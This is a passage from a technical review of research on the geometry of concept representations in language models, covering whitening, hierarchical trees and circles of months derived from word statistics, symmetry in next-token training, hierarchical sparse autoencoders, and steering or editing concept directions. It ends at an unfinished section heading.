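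In a small vocabulary, whitening removes all information about meaning from the geometry of the word vectors. The earlier arrangement with the animals close together had "dog" at (1, 0.5), "trout" at (1, -0.5) and "rose" at (-2, 0). The variance is 2 along the first axis and 1/6 along the second. Dividing each coordinate by the square root of the variance along its axis gives (0.71, 1.22), (0.71, -1.22) and (-1.41, 0), and all three cosines become -0.5. Whitening makes the pairwise cosines equal in this way for any V words whose centred vectors span V - 1 dimensions. In the theory of shared next words, hierarchy came from unequal singular values. Whitening makes these values equal, which leaves a simplex ETF.

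Golechha and colleagues make the same point with a vocabulary of six letters. They call three of them "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and divide the bleggs further. Once whitening has made the six vectors perpendicular, every theorem about hierarchies holds for these invented categories. The same is true of nonsense categories in the earlier table of four words, whose vectors are all perpendicular. For example, the category of "dog" and "rose" has the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which satisfies the definition, and subtracting it from "dog" leaves a vector perpendicular to the category vector.

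Gemma has about 125 tokens per dimension, so whitening can't make all its word vectors perpendicular, but it does determine how similar they are on average. Let G be the table of whitened vectors, with one row per token. Whitening means that $G^\top G = V I$, so the squared inner products of all pairs of tokens add up to $V^2 d$ and average d. If every vector has squared length d, which is the average after whitening, a typical cosine has size $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.02. This holds for any word vectors that use all 2,048 dimensions, trained or random.

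The critics are therefore right that vectors are usually perpendicular after whitening, and that this proves nothing by itself. But a few thousand animal words could have cosines of 0.3 with each other without changing the average over 256,000 tokens much, and the semantic information is in these exceptions. Siblings are still similar after whitening in Gemma, so whitening has not erased all of that information.

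Nava and Wyart report that their conclusions about Gemma hold with and without whitening. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' result because the two findings concern different properties. Nava and Wyart's main test takes 15 words that form a small tree and checks whether the strongest directions among them separate broad branches before narrow ones. Stretching the space can ruin right angles without changing that order.

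Softmax gives the same probabilities in all of these coordinates, so predictions cannot determine which are right, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. In Park's account, the claim that the animal vector raises the logits of "dog" and "trout" equally does not depend on the coordinates. But whether two concept vectors are perpendicular depends on the choice of A, and so on the assumption that the scores of separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

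### Families of languages

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the same methods to a hierarchy outside WordNet. They took four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), and studied all 28 pairwise contrasts in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each contrast, they averaged the differences between the word vectors of translations, such as "king" and "roi", using only single-token words.

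They tested whether a contrast has a consistent direction by leaving out one pair of translations at a time and projecting it onto the average of the others. For most pairs of languages the projections were clearly positive, while projections of random word pairs averaged about 0. Results were weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

After whitening, most contrasts that shared no language were nearly perpendicular. Because this can happen in any high-dimensional space, Marinov and colleagues looked at the exceptions, which mostly followed known similarities between languages. Contrasts involving German also overlapped with a direction for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns, so some of the similarity between languages comes from spelling.

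The four languages of each family formed a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the family's vector. Neither finding is informative by itself. Four points in general position always form a tetrahedron, and combining the languages' word lists to make the family's list would be enough to make the angles close to 90 degrees. Marinov and colleagues give no baseline with random families. Their observation that similar languages are closer together within the tetrahedron is more informative, because this would not happen if the corners were random or formed a simplex ETF.

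Adding a language direction to the context vector shifted the odds between translations as expected, and larger additions produced larger shifts. However, this gave only limited control over the models' output. The researchers attribute the difficulty partly to words that consist of several tokens.

The method needs a word vector for every member of a category, so it cannot handle members whose names are more than one token. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, give the example that it cannot represent Babe Ruth as a baseball player. Golechha and colleagues doubt that it can define concepts such as sycophancy or truthfulness, because no list of single words captures them. The method also applies only to the last layer, where the model takes inner products of context vectors and word vectors. Park and colleagues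 call the geometry of the earlier layers an important open question.

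## Trees and circles derived from word co-occurrence

Park and colleagues derived the geometry of categories from how a concept vector should affect a model's predictions, whereas Nava and Wyart start from the text. They assume that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur near each other, and prove that this is enough to arrange word vectors as a tree. The proof builds on word2vec, the 2013 method that gives each word a vector based on the words around it.

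### The table behind word2vec

Word2vec moves a window over a text and collects pairs of nearby words. For each real pair, it also draws k pairs at random. Training raises the inner product of the two vectors in real pairs and lowers it in random ones. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word i and $P_{ij}$ the share of real pairs that consist of i and j. A random pair consists of i and j with probability $P_iP_j$. If x is the inner product for this pair, its contribution to the loss is

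$$-P_{ij}\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} \;-\; k\,P_iP_j\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{x}}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x = \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} - \ln k.$$

Levy and Goldberg published this result in 2014. The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is 0 for two words that occur together as often as expected by chance and positive if they do so more often. With enough dimensions, word2vec therefore splits a table of PMI values into two sets of vectors, much as the last layer of a language model splits its logits into word vectors and context vectors.

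The result leaves two gaps. Pairs that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, and with fewer dimensions than words, the vectors cannot match every entry. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, review a later result that closes both gaps, which Karkada had published with three co-authors in 2025. It replaces word2vec's loss with a quadratic approximation, so that training minimises $\|WW^\top - M\|^2$ with

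$$M_{ij} = \frac{2(R_{ij}-1)}{R_{ij}+1}, \qquad R_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

The entries of M lie between -2 and 2 and are close to the PMI when R is near 1. If two words occur together 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is 0.59 and their entry in M is 0.57.

An eigenvector of M is a pattern over the words, and its eigenvalue is the strength of that pattern. Eigenvectors play the same role here as singular directions do for the data-sparsity matrix. The best d-dimensional word vectors use the d eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. This formula gives the exact solution for the approximate loss, but only a close one for word2vec itself.

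### Nearby words and shared contexts

The co-occurrence table and the data-sparsity matrix contain different information about the same text:

| | Co-occurrence table | Data-sparsity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | Single words | Whole contexts |
| Entry | How far the pair exceeds chance | Whether the word ever follows the context |
| Word order | Ignored | Only the text before the word counts |
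| Word frequency | Divided out | Common words have more ones |

They can also differ in which words they make similar. When there are enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, the Gram matrix of the word2vec vectors is M, so words have similar vectors if they occur near each other. "Dog" and "leash" would then have similar vectors, although one can rarely replace the other in a sentence. The data-sparsity matrix makes words similar if they follow the same contexts, as "dog" and "trout" do.

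The difference is smaller in the original word2vec, which gives every word one vector as the centre of a window and another as a neighbour. Karkada and colleagues show that, with suitable starting weights, the Gram matrix of the centre vectors is the square root of $MM^\top$. In the theory of shared next words, the Gram matrix of the word vectors is the square root of $\tilde S\tilde S^\top$. Both formulas compare whole rows, so words that appear in the same contexts get similar vectors.

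### How a tree splits

Nava and Wyart measured co-occurrence in English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 positions apart and giving closer pairs more weight. The average entry of M fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps d between two words in WordNet, following the curve

$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}.$$

The last column below converts the fitted entries back into frequencies relative to chance.

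| Steps | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.97 | 120 |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.57 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.01 | 1.01 |

A word that has just appeared is very likely to appear again, which explains the large value in the first row. The other effects are modest, and individual pairs deviate from the averages. The theory omits these deviations and sets every entry of M to f(d).

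Take a tree of seven words. "Organism" has the children "plant" and "animal", "plant" has the children "flower" and "tree", and "animal" has the children "bird" and "fish". Filling the 7-by-7 table with f(d) gives these leading eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
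| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | -0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | -0.39 | -0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | -0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | -0.71 |

In the strongest pattern, all seven words have the same sign. The next one separates plants from animals, and the two after that separate the siblings at the bottom of the tree. The remaining eigenvalues are 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. Nava and Wyart prove that every symmetric tree produces splits like these, for any f that is positive and decreases with distance.

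1. Exchanging the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch changes no distance in the tree, so it leaves the table unchanged. The same holds for exchanging "flower" with "tree".
2. Consider a pattern with opposite values on the plant and animal branches. "Organism" is equally far from both, so their contributions to it cancel. Multiplying the pattern by the table gives another pattern with opposite values on the two branches. The eigenvectors for this split can therefore be found among such patterns alone.
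3. These patterns have two free numbers, one for "plant" and one shared by "flower" and "tree". In suitably scaled coordinates, the table acts on them as
$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.80 & 0.74 \\ 0.74 & 2.11 \end{pmatrix},$$
which has the eigenvalues 2.71 and 1.20.
4. A pattern that separates only "flower" from "tree" has one free number, and its eigenvalue is f(0) - f(2), or 1.80. This number is also the upper-left entry of the matrix in step 3. In larger trees, too, the matrix for a lower split is a corner of the matrix for a higher one. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than that of such a corner, so a higher split is always at least as strong.

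The leading eigenvectors of the splits therefore run from coarse to fine, but the second eigenvector of the plant-animal split, with eigenvalue 1.20, comes after the finer splits. Word2vec keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so a model with few dimensions would retain the broad categories and lose the narrow ones.

Real data should show the broad plant-animal split much more clearly than the fine splits between siblings, because small amounts of noise in the table mix eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close together. The eigenvalue for the plant-animal split is at least 0.76 away from any other, but those for the sibling splits are only 0.07 away from that of the next pattern, which distinguishes levels of the tree.

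The tree structure is also weak. If we centre the vectors of "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the cosine is -0.26 between siblings and -0.37 between a plant and an animal. In a simplex, all the cosines would be -0.33. In the earlier example with "dog", "trout", "rose" and "oak", a single shared context of each kind moved the cosines further from -0.33, to -0.07 and -0.46. Each word's co-occurrence with itself dominates the table and pushes the vectors towards equal spacing.

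### The test on Gemma

Nava and Wyart compared these predictions with two sets of vectors for 11,735 English nouns. They computed word2vec vectors from the eigenvectors of M with the 2,048 largest positive eigenvalues. They also took word vectors of the same dimension from Gemma-2B and whitened them as Park and colleagues had done. They sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each word at the top. In each tree, every word above the bottom level has two children.

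Comparing eigenvectors one by one would be misleading, because splits with equal eigenvalues can mix freely. They therefore compared the spaces that the k strongest eigenvectors span:

$$g(k) = \frac1k\,\|U_k^\top V_k\|^2.$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the k strongest eigenvectors of the measured Gram matrix, and the columns of $V_k$ are the predicted eigenvectors. For k = 1, g(k) is the squared cosine between two patterns. For larger k, g(k) is 1 if both sets span the same space, and k/15 on average if one of the spaces is random. Summing g(k) - k/15 over all k gives each tree a single score of at most 7.

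In both sets of vectors, the alignment was well above a baseline that assigned the vectors to random words across the vocabulary. It was also above a stricter baseline that shuffled the 15 vectors of each tree among the positions in that tree. This shuffling preserves every pairwise similarity and removes only the match between similarity and position. Using smaller trees of seven words raised the number of usable top words from 21 to 144, and most of them still scored above the stricter baseline.

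Nava and Wyart also gave Gemma-2B and a small Llama model single words without context, such as "Animal", and recorded the vectors in the middle layer. These vectors aligned with the predicted tree better than shuffled vectors did, but far less well than the word vectors did. Single words are an unusual input, so this test may understate how well the middle layers represent categories in ordinary text.

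For Gemma, the test shows that similarity between word vectors falls with distance in WordNet, roughly as predicted, but it does not show that co-occurrence is the cause. The proof requires only a table whose entries depend on distance and decrease as distance grows, and shared next words could produce such a table just as nearby words could. The alignment also stayed above both baselines when a power law replaced the exponential curve, so the test is not sensitive to the exact statistics of the text.

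### Does hierarchy need its own mechanism?

The vectors that Nava and Wyart derived from f(d) alone also passed Park and colleagues' parent-child test. In the seven-word tree, each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, so the animal vector averages those of "animal", "bird" and "fish". The difference between the child and parent vectors is then nearly orthogonal to the parent vector, with a cosine of -0.04 for birds within animals and -0.02 for animals within organisms.

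However, perpendicular word vectors of equal length would give exactly 0, so co-occurrence slightly disturbs the right angle rather than creating it. The right angles are therefore as weak evidence for the co-occurrence theory as they were for Park and colleagues' theory. The test on held-out words is stronger evidence. With the fitted vectors, as in Gemma, words left out of the estimate projected onto their category's vector more strongly than random words did, although the results varied more.

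From these results, Nava and Wyart conclude that hierarchical geometry "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism". This is fair, because word2vec only matches pairs of words and its vectors still split into plants and animals. Finding the same split in Gemma therefore doesn't show that Gemma has learned a special way of handling categories.

The paper closes with a stronger claim, which none of its experiments test, that the geometry may be useful for function but "is not driven by it". Its theorems cover word2vec, and it lists the training of transformers as an open problem. It also excludes ambiguous words, whose meanings a language model can tell apart only by using context. A direct test would be to retrain a language model on text with altered co-occurrences and check whether its tree changes accordingly.

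The two theories are also compatible. Park and colleagues study how adding the animal vector to a context vector changes the predictions, and Nava and Wyart study why animal words share a component. Co-occurrence could produce that component, and adding it could still raise the probabilities of all animal words evenly.

### Why months form a circle

In real text, January occurs more often near February than near July. Karkada and colleagues found in Wikipedia that the co-occurrence of two months depends mainly on the interval between them. The tree theory doesn't account for this, because the twelve months are siblings in a taxonomy and any two of them are two steps apart. The theory therefore gives every pair the same co-occurrence, which would make the months form a simplex.

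The four seasons are the simplest case of this pattern. Let a be the entry for a season with itself, b for neighbouring seasons and c for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} a & b & c & b \\ b & a & b & c \\ c & b & a & b \\ b & c & b & a \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above it, shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. One can check by multiplication that it has these eigenvectors:

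| | spring | summer | autumn | winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seasons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | a + 2b + c |
| Spring or autumn | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0 | a - c |
| Summer or winter | 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 | a - c |
| Alternating | 1 | -1 | 1 | -1 | a - 2b + c |

If neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones (b > c), the two equal eigenvalues are larger than the eigenvalue of the alternating pattern. Centring removes the pattern shared by all seasons, which leaves the directions of the two equal eigenvalues as the strongest. These directions place spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (-1, 0) and winter at (0, -1), in order around a circle. If b equals c, the last three eigenvalues are equal, and the seasons form a tetrahedron, which is a simplex, instead of a circle.

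For n words spaced evenly around a cycle, let C(j) be the entry for two words j places apart. The eigenvectors are waves that repeat k times around the cycle, $\cos(2\pi kx/n)$ and $\sin(2\pi kx/n)$, where x is the word's position. They come in pairs because shifting a wave by one place gives a mixture of the same sine and cosine. Both have the eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} C(j)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{n}.$$

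Suppose the matrix entry for two months is 1 when they are the same month and halves with each month of separation. The waves that repeat once a year then have an eigenvalue of 1.98, those that repeat twice have 0.98, and those that repeat three times have 0.61. After centring, the two yearly waves account for 44 percent of the variance and the two half-yearly waves for 22 percent. A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows a circle, although the months lie on a closed curve that extends into other dimensions.

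A circle cannot be represented by a single direction. April and October are both in the middle of the axis from January to July, so a second axis is needed to distinguish them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues had reported that language models represent days and months as circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025). Such multi-dimensional features do not fit the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each concept has one direction. The circles may help a model answer questions such as which month comes five months after November, since adding five months corresponds to a rotation.

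### Months, years and maps

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on word vectors computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, they completed the sentence "The month of the year is" with each month and recorded the model's vector at the month's token. In both cases, the months formed a circle, and the similarities between them resembled those the theory predicted.

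Word2vec has a single vector for the month "May" and the auxiliary verb "may", so "May" disturbed the circle of months, and the researchers left it out when they calculated the circle's directions. In Gemma, the sentence makes the meaning clear, and the arrangement of the months became more circular as the vectors passed through the layers. The theory of word pairs does not explain this change, because it gives each word the same vector in every context.

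Years have no cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve, again with ripples. The word vectors for 1700 to 2020 followed such a curve, with kinks around the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses disproportionately often. In Gemma, which processes numbers digit by digit, years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also had more similar vectors than their distance in time would suggest. For the 48 contiguous US states, coordinates along the strongest directions varied smoothly across the map, as the theory predicts if the names of nearby states occur together more often.

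The slow waves also explain how a linear formula can recover a date or a location from a vector. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for words evenly spaced on a cycle or a repeating grid, the squared error of the best linear formula using the $r$ strongest directions falls roughly as $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for time and 2 for geography. In the word vectors for years, the training error fell at about the predicted rate.

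### Removing the evidence

The circle of months depends on more than how often months occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, the value for words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, computed from the altered table of 25,000 words, still placed the months around a circle in the right order. This is very unlikely to be an accident, because twelve months have about 20 million possible circular orders, counting mirror images as the same.

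The information came from the months' co-occurrence with other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". The circle still appeared without any co-occurrence between months when the researchers kept only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but it disappeared when they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers "one" to "seventeen".

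The word vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, so they use only the strongest eigenvectors. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of words that depend on the time of year. If there are many such words, the experiment barely changes the strongest eigenvectors, because it alters only 144 entries. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors would also reproduce the zeros, at least if the table had no negative eigenvalues.

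This makes the geometry less dependent on direct co-occurrence than the formula for M suggests. Months can have similar representations because they appear alongside the same words, which is closer to the idea of shared next words. Rewriting a few sentences about a concept would therefore probably not change how a model arranges it.

For both trees and circles, the theory treats the co-occurrence table as a Gram matrix. A Gram matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, but about half of the nonzero eigenvalues of the Wikipedia table are negative. Karkada and colleagues find that their formulas still predict the waves' shapes and relative strengths, but usually not their absolute size. Nava and Wyart checked that the average similarity still falls with distance in WordNet when they keep only the positive part of the table.

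### Symmetry in next-token training

In *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, Du, He and Su (2026) proved a corresponding result for language models, which learn to predict the next token rather than learning from word pairs as word2vec does. They used the layer-peeled model of Fang and colleagues, which limits the lengths of the vectors instead of using weight decay, but replaced its one-hot labels with soft labels.

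Their example is "A project starts on Monday and finishes on", which might continue with "Tuesday" 50 percent of the time, "Wednesday" 30 percent and "Thursday" 20 percent. If the project starts on Tuesday, the same percentages apply one day later, and so on through the week. Shifting every day by one place then leaves the set of soft labels unchanged.

The proof resembles the renaming argument for the simplex. Du and colleagues rewrite the problem in terms of the logits, which makes it convex, with exactly one solution when each column of logits must sum to zero. Shifting the days turns an optimal logit table into another optimal one. Because the solution is unique, the two tables must be equal, so the logit table is circulant. The Gram matrices of the word vectors and the context vectors are also circulant.

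A separate theorem with a similar proof shows that the word vectors form a simplex when the labels have more symmetry. If every reordering of the words leaves the set of labels unchanged, all pairs of word vectors must have the same cosine, even though the labels are soft. For the days of the week, only shifts leave the set unchanged, so the cosine can vary with the interval between two days.

It does not have to vary, because a simplex is also circulant. If the only contexts are of the form "Today is Monday. Tomorrow is", each has one correct answer, the labels are one-hot, and the days form a simplex. A circle requires contexts that allow several neighbouring days. The theory of shared next words shows how large the effect can be. If each of seven contexts allows three consecutive days, the data-sparsity matrix passes the test of Zhao and colleagues for the exact solution, and the word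 vectors have these cosines:

| Interval between days | One day per context | Three consecutive days per context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.17 | 0.15 |
| 2 | -0.17 | -0.14 |
| 3 | -0.17 | -0.52 |

These values apply when weight decay approaches zero. If the limits on the vectors are very tight instead, training keeps only the strongest pair of waves, and the percentages in the project example give a perfect circle. So next-token training can produce circles without word2vec's loss or a table of word pairs.

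Du and colleagues apply their theorems to small sets of words, such as the seven weekdays, because the theorems require at least as many dimensions as words. They treat each set as if the rest of the vocabulary did not exist, and leave the full vocabulary to future work. The symmetry also has to be exact, which is unlikely in real text. For example, they treat "fork", "knife", "plate", "cup" and "glass" as interchangeable, but after "She drank from a", "cup" and "glass" are more likely than the other three. For the symmetry to be exact, contexts that favour "fork" and "glass" would have to be just as common as those that favour "cup" and "glass".

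They compared the predictions with seven open models, including Mistral-7B, two gpt-oss models and GPT-2 XL. For each set of words, they measured how far the Gram matrix of the centred word vectors was from a simplex or from the nearest circulant matrix, on a scale from 0 to 1. They report approximate agreement but no null baseline. Low distances are weak evidence here, because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular and equally long, so they almost form a simplex after centring. By a rough calculation, five random vectors would be about 0.03 from a simplex, and seven would be about 0.04 from a circulant matrix. The distance to a circulant matrix also does not measure whether neighbouring days are more similar than distant ones, which would be more informative.

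A test of context vectors is more convincing. Du and colleagues gave the models six prompts such as "Among three primary colors, orange is a mix of red and". The answer is "yellow", as it is for the prompt about green and blue. The theory predicts that these two prompts have similar context vectors, although they share no colour word. It predicts less similarity between the prompts about orange and red and about orange and yellow, which share the word "orange" but have different answers. If similarity came from shared wording, the pattern would be reversed. The larger instruction-tuned models broadly matched the prediction. GPT-2 XL deviated more, and it was also the only model that did not give most of the probability to the correct colours.

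## What the geometry offers for interpreting language models

Interpretability researchers want to identify the concepts a model represents from its vectors, and to change its behaviour by changing those vectors. A geometric finding should pass three tests before anyone relies on it for either purpose. It should beat a null baseline, because lists of random words form simplices too. It should predict data that weren't used to find it, as Gemma's category vectors did for held-out words. Finally, moving the model's vectors along the proposed direction should change its output as expected, and by more than a random change of the same size does.

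Not every use has to meet all three demands. A monitor that flags certain topics only has to classify new texts correctly, whether or not the model uses the direction. For steering, only the change in output matters. An explanation of how a model arrives at an answer has to meet all three.

### Features with sub-features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

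$$x \approx \sum_{j \in A} z_j d_j.$$

Here x is the vector at some layer, and the dictionary entries $d_j$ are called features. The set A contains the features that are active for this x, for example the 32 with the largest strengths $z_j$. Training minimises the squared distance between x and the sum. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

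Larger dictionaries reconstruct x better, but their features tend to become too specific. A feature for dogs may split into many features for breeds, with none left for dogs in general. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, tried to prevent this with an idea from Park and colleagues, that the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus an offset that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Their version computes

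$$x \approx \sum_{j \in A} \big(z_j d_j + y_j e_j\big).$$

Each broad feature $d_j$ has 16 or 64 sub-features, confined to a subspace of four or eight dimensions. The network selects one of them, $e_j$, with strength $y_j$. Sub-features can be active only when their broad feature is, so the network can skip most of them for any given x. The design does not depend on the offset being perpendicular to the broad feature, and those right angles turned out to be weak evidence.

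Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical autoencoder on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, computed from Wikipedia articles in many languages. With 64 sub-features per feature, it reconstructed the vectors about as well as a standard autoencoder that needed four times as much computation. Some of this gain would come from the extra sub-features even if they had no hierarchical meaning. Muchane and colleagues did not report a comparison with a fairer baseline, an existing design that also activates only part of its dictionary for each vector but has no broad and narrow levels.

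A more informative test used 1,000 English passages translated into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight most active features at the end of each version. The English and French versions shared 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 for the standard autoencoder, and the French and Spanish versions shared 5.1 instead of 4.4. The improvement was similar for all six language pairs. In another test, broad features for a word's first letter had fewer gaps where a more specific feature was active instead.

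The learned hierarchies are looser than the theory's. A feature for marriage has sub-features for divorce and engagement, and one for the Bay Area has a sub-feature for Stanford, but divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area. The training objective rewards any sub-feature that improves the reconstruction when its broad feature is active, whether its concept is a kind of the broad one or just often comes up with it. The architecture also produces two levels from any data, just as sorting words by sign always produces a tree.

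Muchane and colleagues acknowledge that some features are hard to interpret and that reconstruction is far from perfect. When they applied the method to Gemma's word vectors, most sub-features were barely active. For "Queen", a feature for kings had a strength of 0.53, while its sub-feature for crowns had about -0.001. They judged the hierarchies by looking at examples and did not use an untrained model as a baseline. That baseline matters because Heap and colleagues, whom they cite, reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can seem to find interpretable features even in randomly initialised transformers. They also did not test whether adding a sub-feature changes the text a model writes in the expected way.

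### Angles that predict side effects

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared the angles between concept directions with human judgements from a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft to hard and beautiful to ugly. They computed a word's vector by averaging a model's internal vectors over four short prompts about the word. They computed a direction for each of 32 scales by averaging the vector differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" minus "bad" and "great" minus "terrible". The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 70B and two sizes of Qwen3.

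In the Llama models, the correlation between a word's position along a direction and its human rating ranged from 0.3 to just over 0.8, depending on the scale. The directions were also related to each other as the scales were in the survey. For example, if people tended to rate beautiful things as soft, the directions for beauty and softness had a positive cosine. Both results are predictions, because the ratings were not used to construct the directions.

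Three dimensions accounted for more than 45 percent of the variance among the 32 directions in the 3B model and more than 33 percent in the 70B model. If the 32 directions were perpendicular, three dimensions would account for 9 percent. That baseline is probably too low, because the internal vectors of language models usually vary much more in some dimensions than in others. Directions built from random word pairs would then overlap too, and Kozlowski and Boutyline did not measure how much.

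They also changed the models' vectors. For example, at the word "piano", they added a vector pointing from ugly to beautiful, a third as long as the model's own vectors there. This made the model more likely to associate "piano" with "soft" rather than "hard". Across all pairs of scales, such side effects grew with the cosine between the two scales' directions.

That is expected if the model's answers about softness depend on the position along the soft-hard direction. Moving a vector a distance $a$ in one direction also moves it $a\cos\theta$ along another direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first, so a cosine of 0.5 moves it half as far along the second. Anyone who plans to steer a model can therefore compute the cosines in advance and see which other traits are likely to change. So far the evidence comes from two-way questions about single words. In the 70B model, all the effects were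 about ten times weaker, including the intended ones.

### How context moves a concept

A concept's representation changes with the context, which a single vector per concept cannot capture. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied these changes in 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that asked for a category, a sensory property, a situation, a feeling or general knowledge. A word's displacement is its vector in one of the other five sentences minus its vector in the neutral one.

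Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less, with correlations between -0.22 and -0.32. Concrete words deviated less from the average direction of movement than abstract ones, with correlations between -0.21 and -0.41. These correlations are consistent across models but account for at most about a sixth of the variation.

To test whether models share this structure, Hu and colleagues used one model, A, to predict displacements in another, B. They held out a fifth of the words and estimated the displacement of each held-out word w from those of the remaining words v:

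$$\hat\phi_B(w) = \frac{\sum_v s_A(w,v)\,\phi_B(v)}{\sum_v |s_A(w,v)|}.$$

The weight $s_A(w,v)$ is the cosine between the displacements of w and v in model A. If "dog" moves like "trout" in Qwen2.5-7B, the formula predicts it will also move like "trout" in Gemma 2 9B. The predictions matched the size and direction of the real displacements better than chance in all three target models. With shuffled weights, or with random vectors in place of the predictions, the match was close to zero.

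In Hu and colleagues' measurements, one shared direction accounts for roughly half of a typical displacement's squared length. The mean squared angle between a displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians, which corresponds to typical angles of 38 to 50 degrees, whereas random directions in so many dimensions would be about 90 degrees apart. This fits their description of steering with a single vector as a useful but incomplete approximation, although they did not test steering. They conclude that no single direction dominates the displacements, because the strongest component accounts for only 7 to 15 percent of the variance. But variance is measured around the average, so that percentage excludes the movement that all words share.

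Language models also resembled each other more than they resembled word2vec or GloVe, two methods that give each word one fixed vector. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the shared geometry reflects more than co-occurrence. The result rules out simple word-pair statistics as a full explanation. But the models learned from overlapping text, so they could also share richer statistics, such as which words can follow the same long contexts.

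### Editing a hierarchy

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* has the clearest steering test of hierarchical directions. Sakata and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Tokyo is part of" and fitted a linear map from the vector for "Tokyo" in an earlier layer to the vector for "Japan" in a later one. They then ran the map backwards to get a direction for "part of Japan" among the vectors for cities. They did this for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and tested the maps on branches they had left out. For places, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

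One test measured whether the directions identify the right parent. In the other, they subtracted the direction for the true parent, added the direction for a different parent, and counted a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability. The table shows their results averaged over the five domains.

| Model | Correct parent identified | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 57% |
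| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 41% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 30% |

Both results are far above their baselines. Shuffling the parents' names reduced identification to less than 2 percent in all four models, and random directions of the same length produced almost no successful edits in Llama 3.1 8B. But a direction can identify what a model represents and still have little influence on its answers. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the correct parent for 80 percent of the organisms, yet only 12 percent of the edits worked.

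They then tested whether editing a place's country also changes its region and continent. After they changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. In edits that should have changed all three levels, the country changed in 30 percent of cases, the region in 56 percent and the continent in 63 percent. If the model had derived the new continent from the new country, the continent could not have changed more often than the country. The direction for a country apparently contains information about its continent, much as Park's corgi vector contains the dog vector. When an edit should have left the region and continent unchanged, it did so in 85 percent of cases.

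The directions are also specific to a domain. Maps fitted on one domain often identified parents in another, but edits with them mostly failed. Using a single map for all domains and levels reduced the success rate of edits in Llama 3.1 8B from 56 to 36 percent. Editing hierarchies this way therefore requires labelled examples from each domain.

### Collapse measures for single tokens

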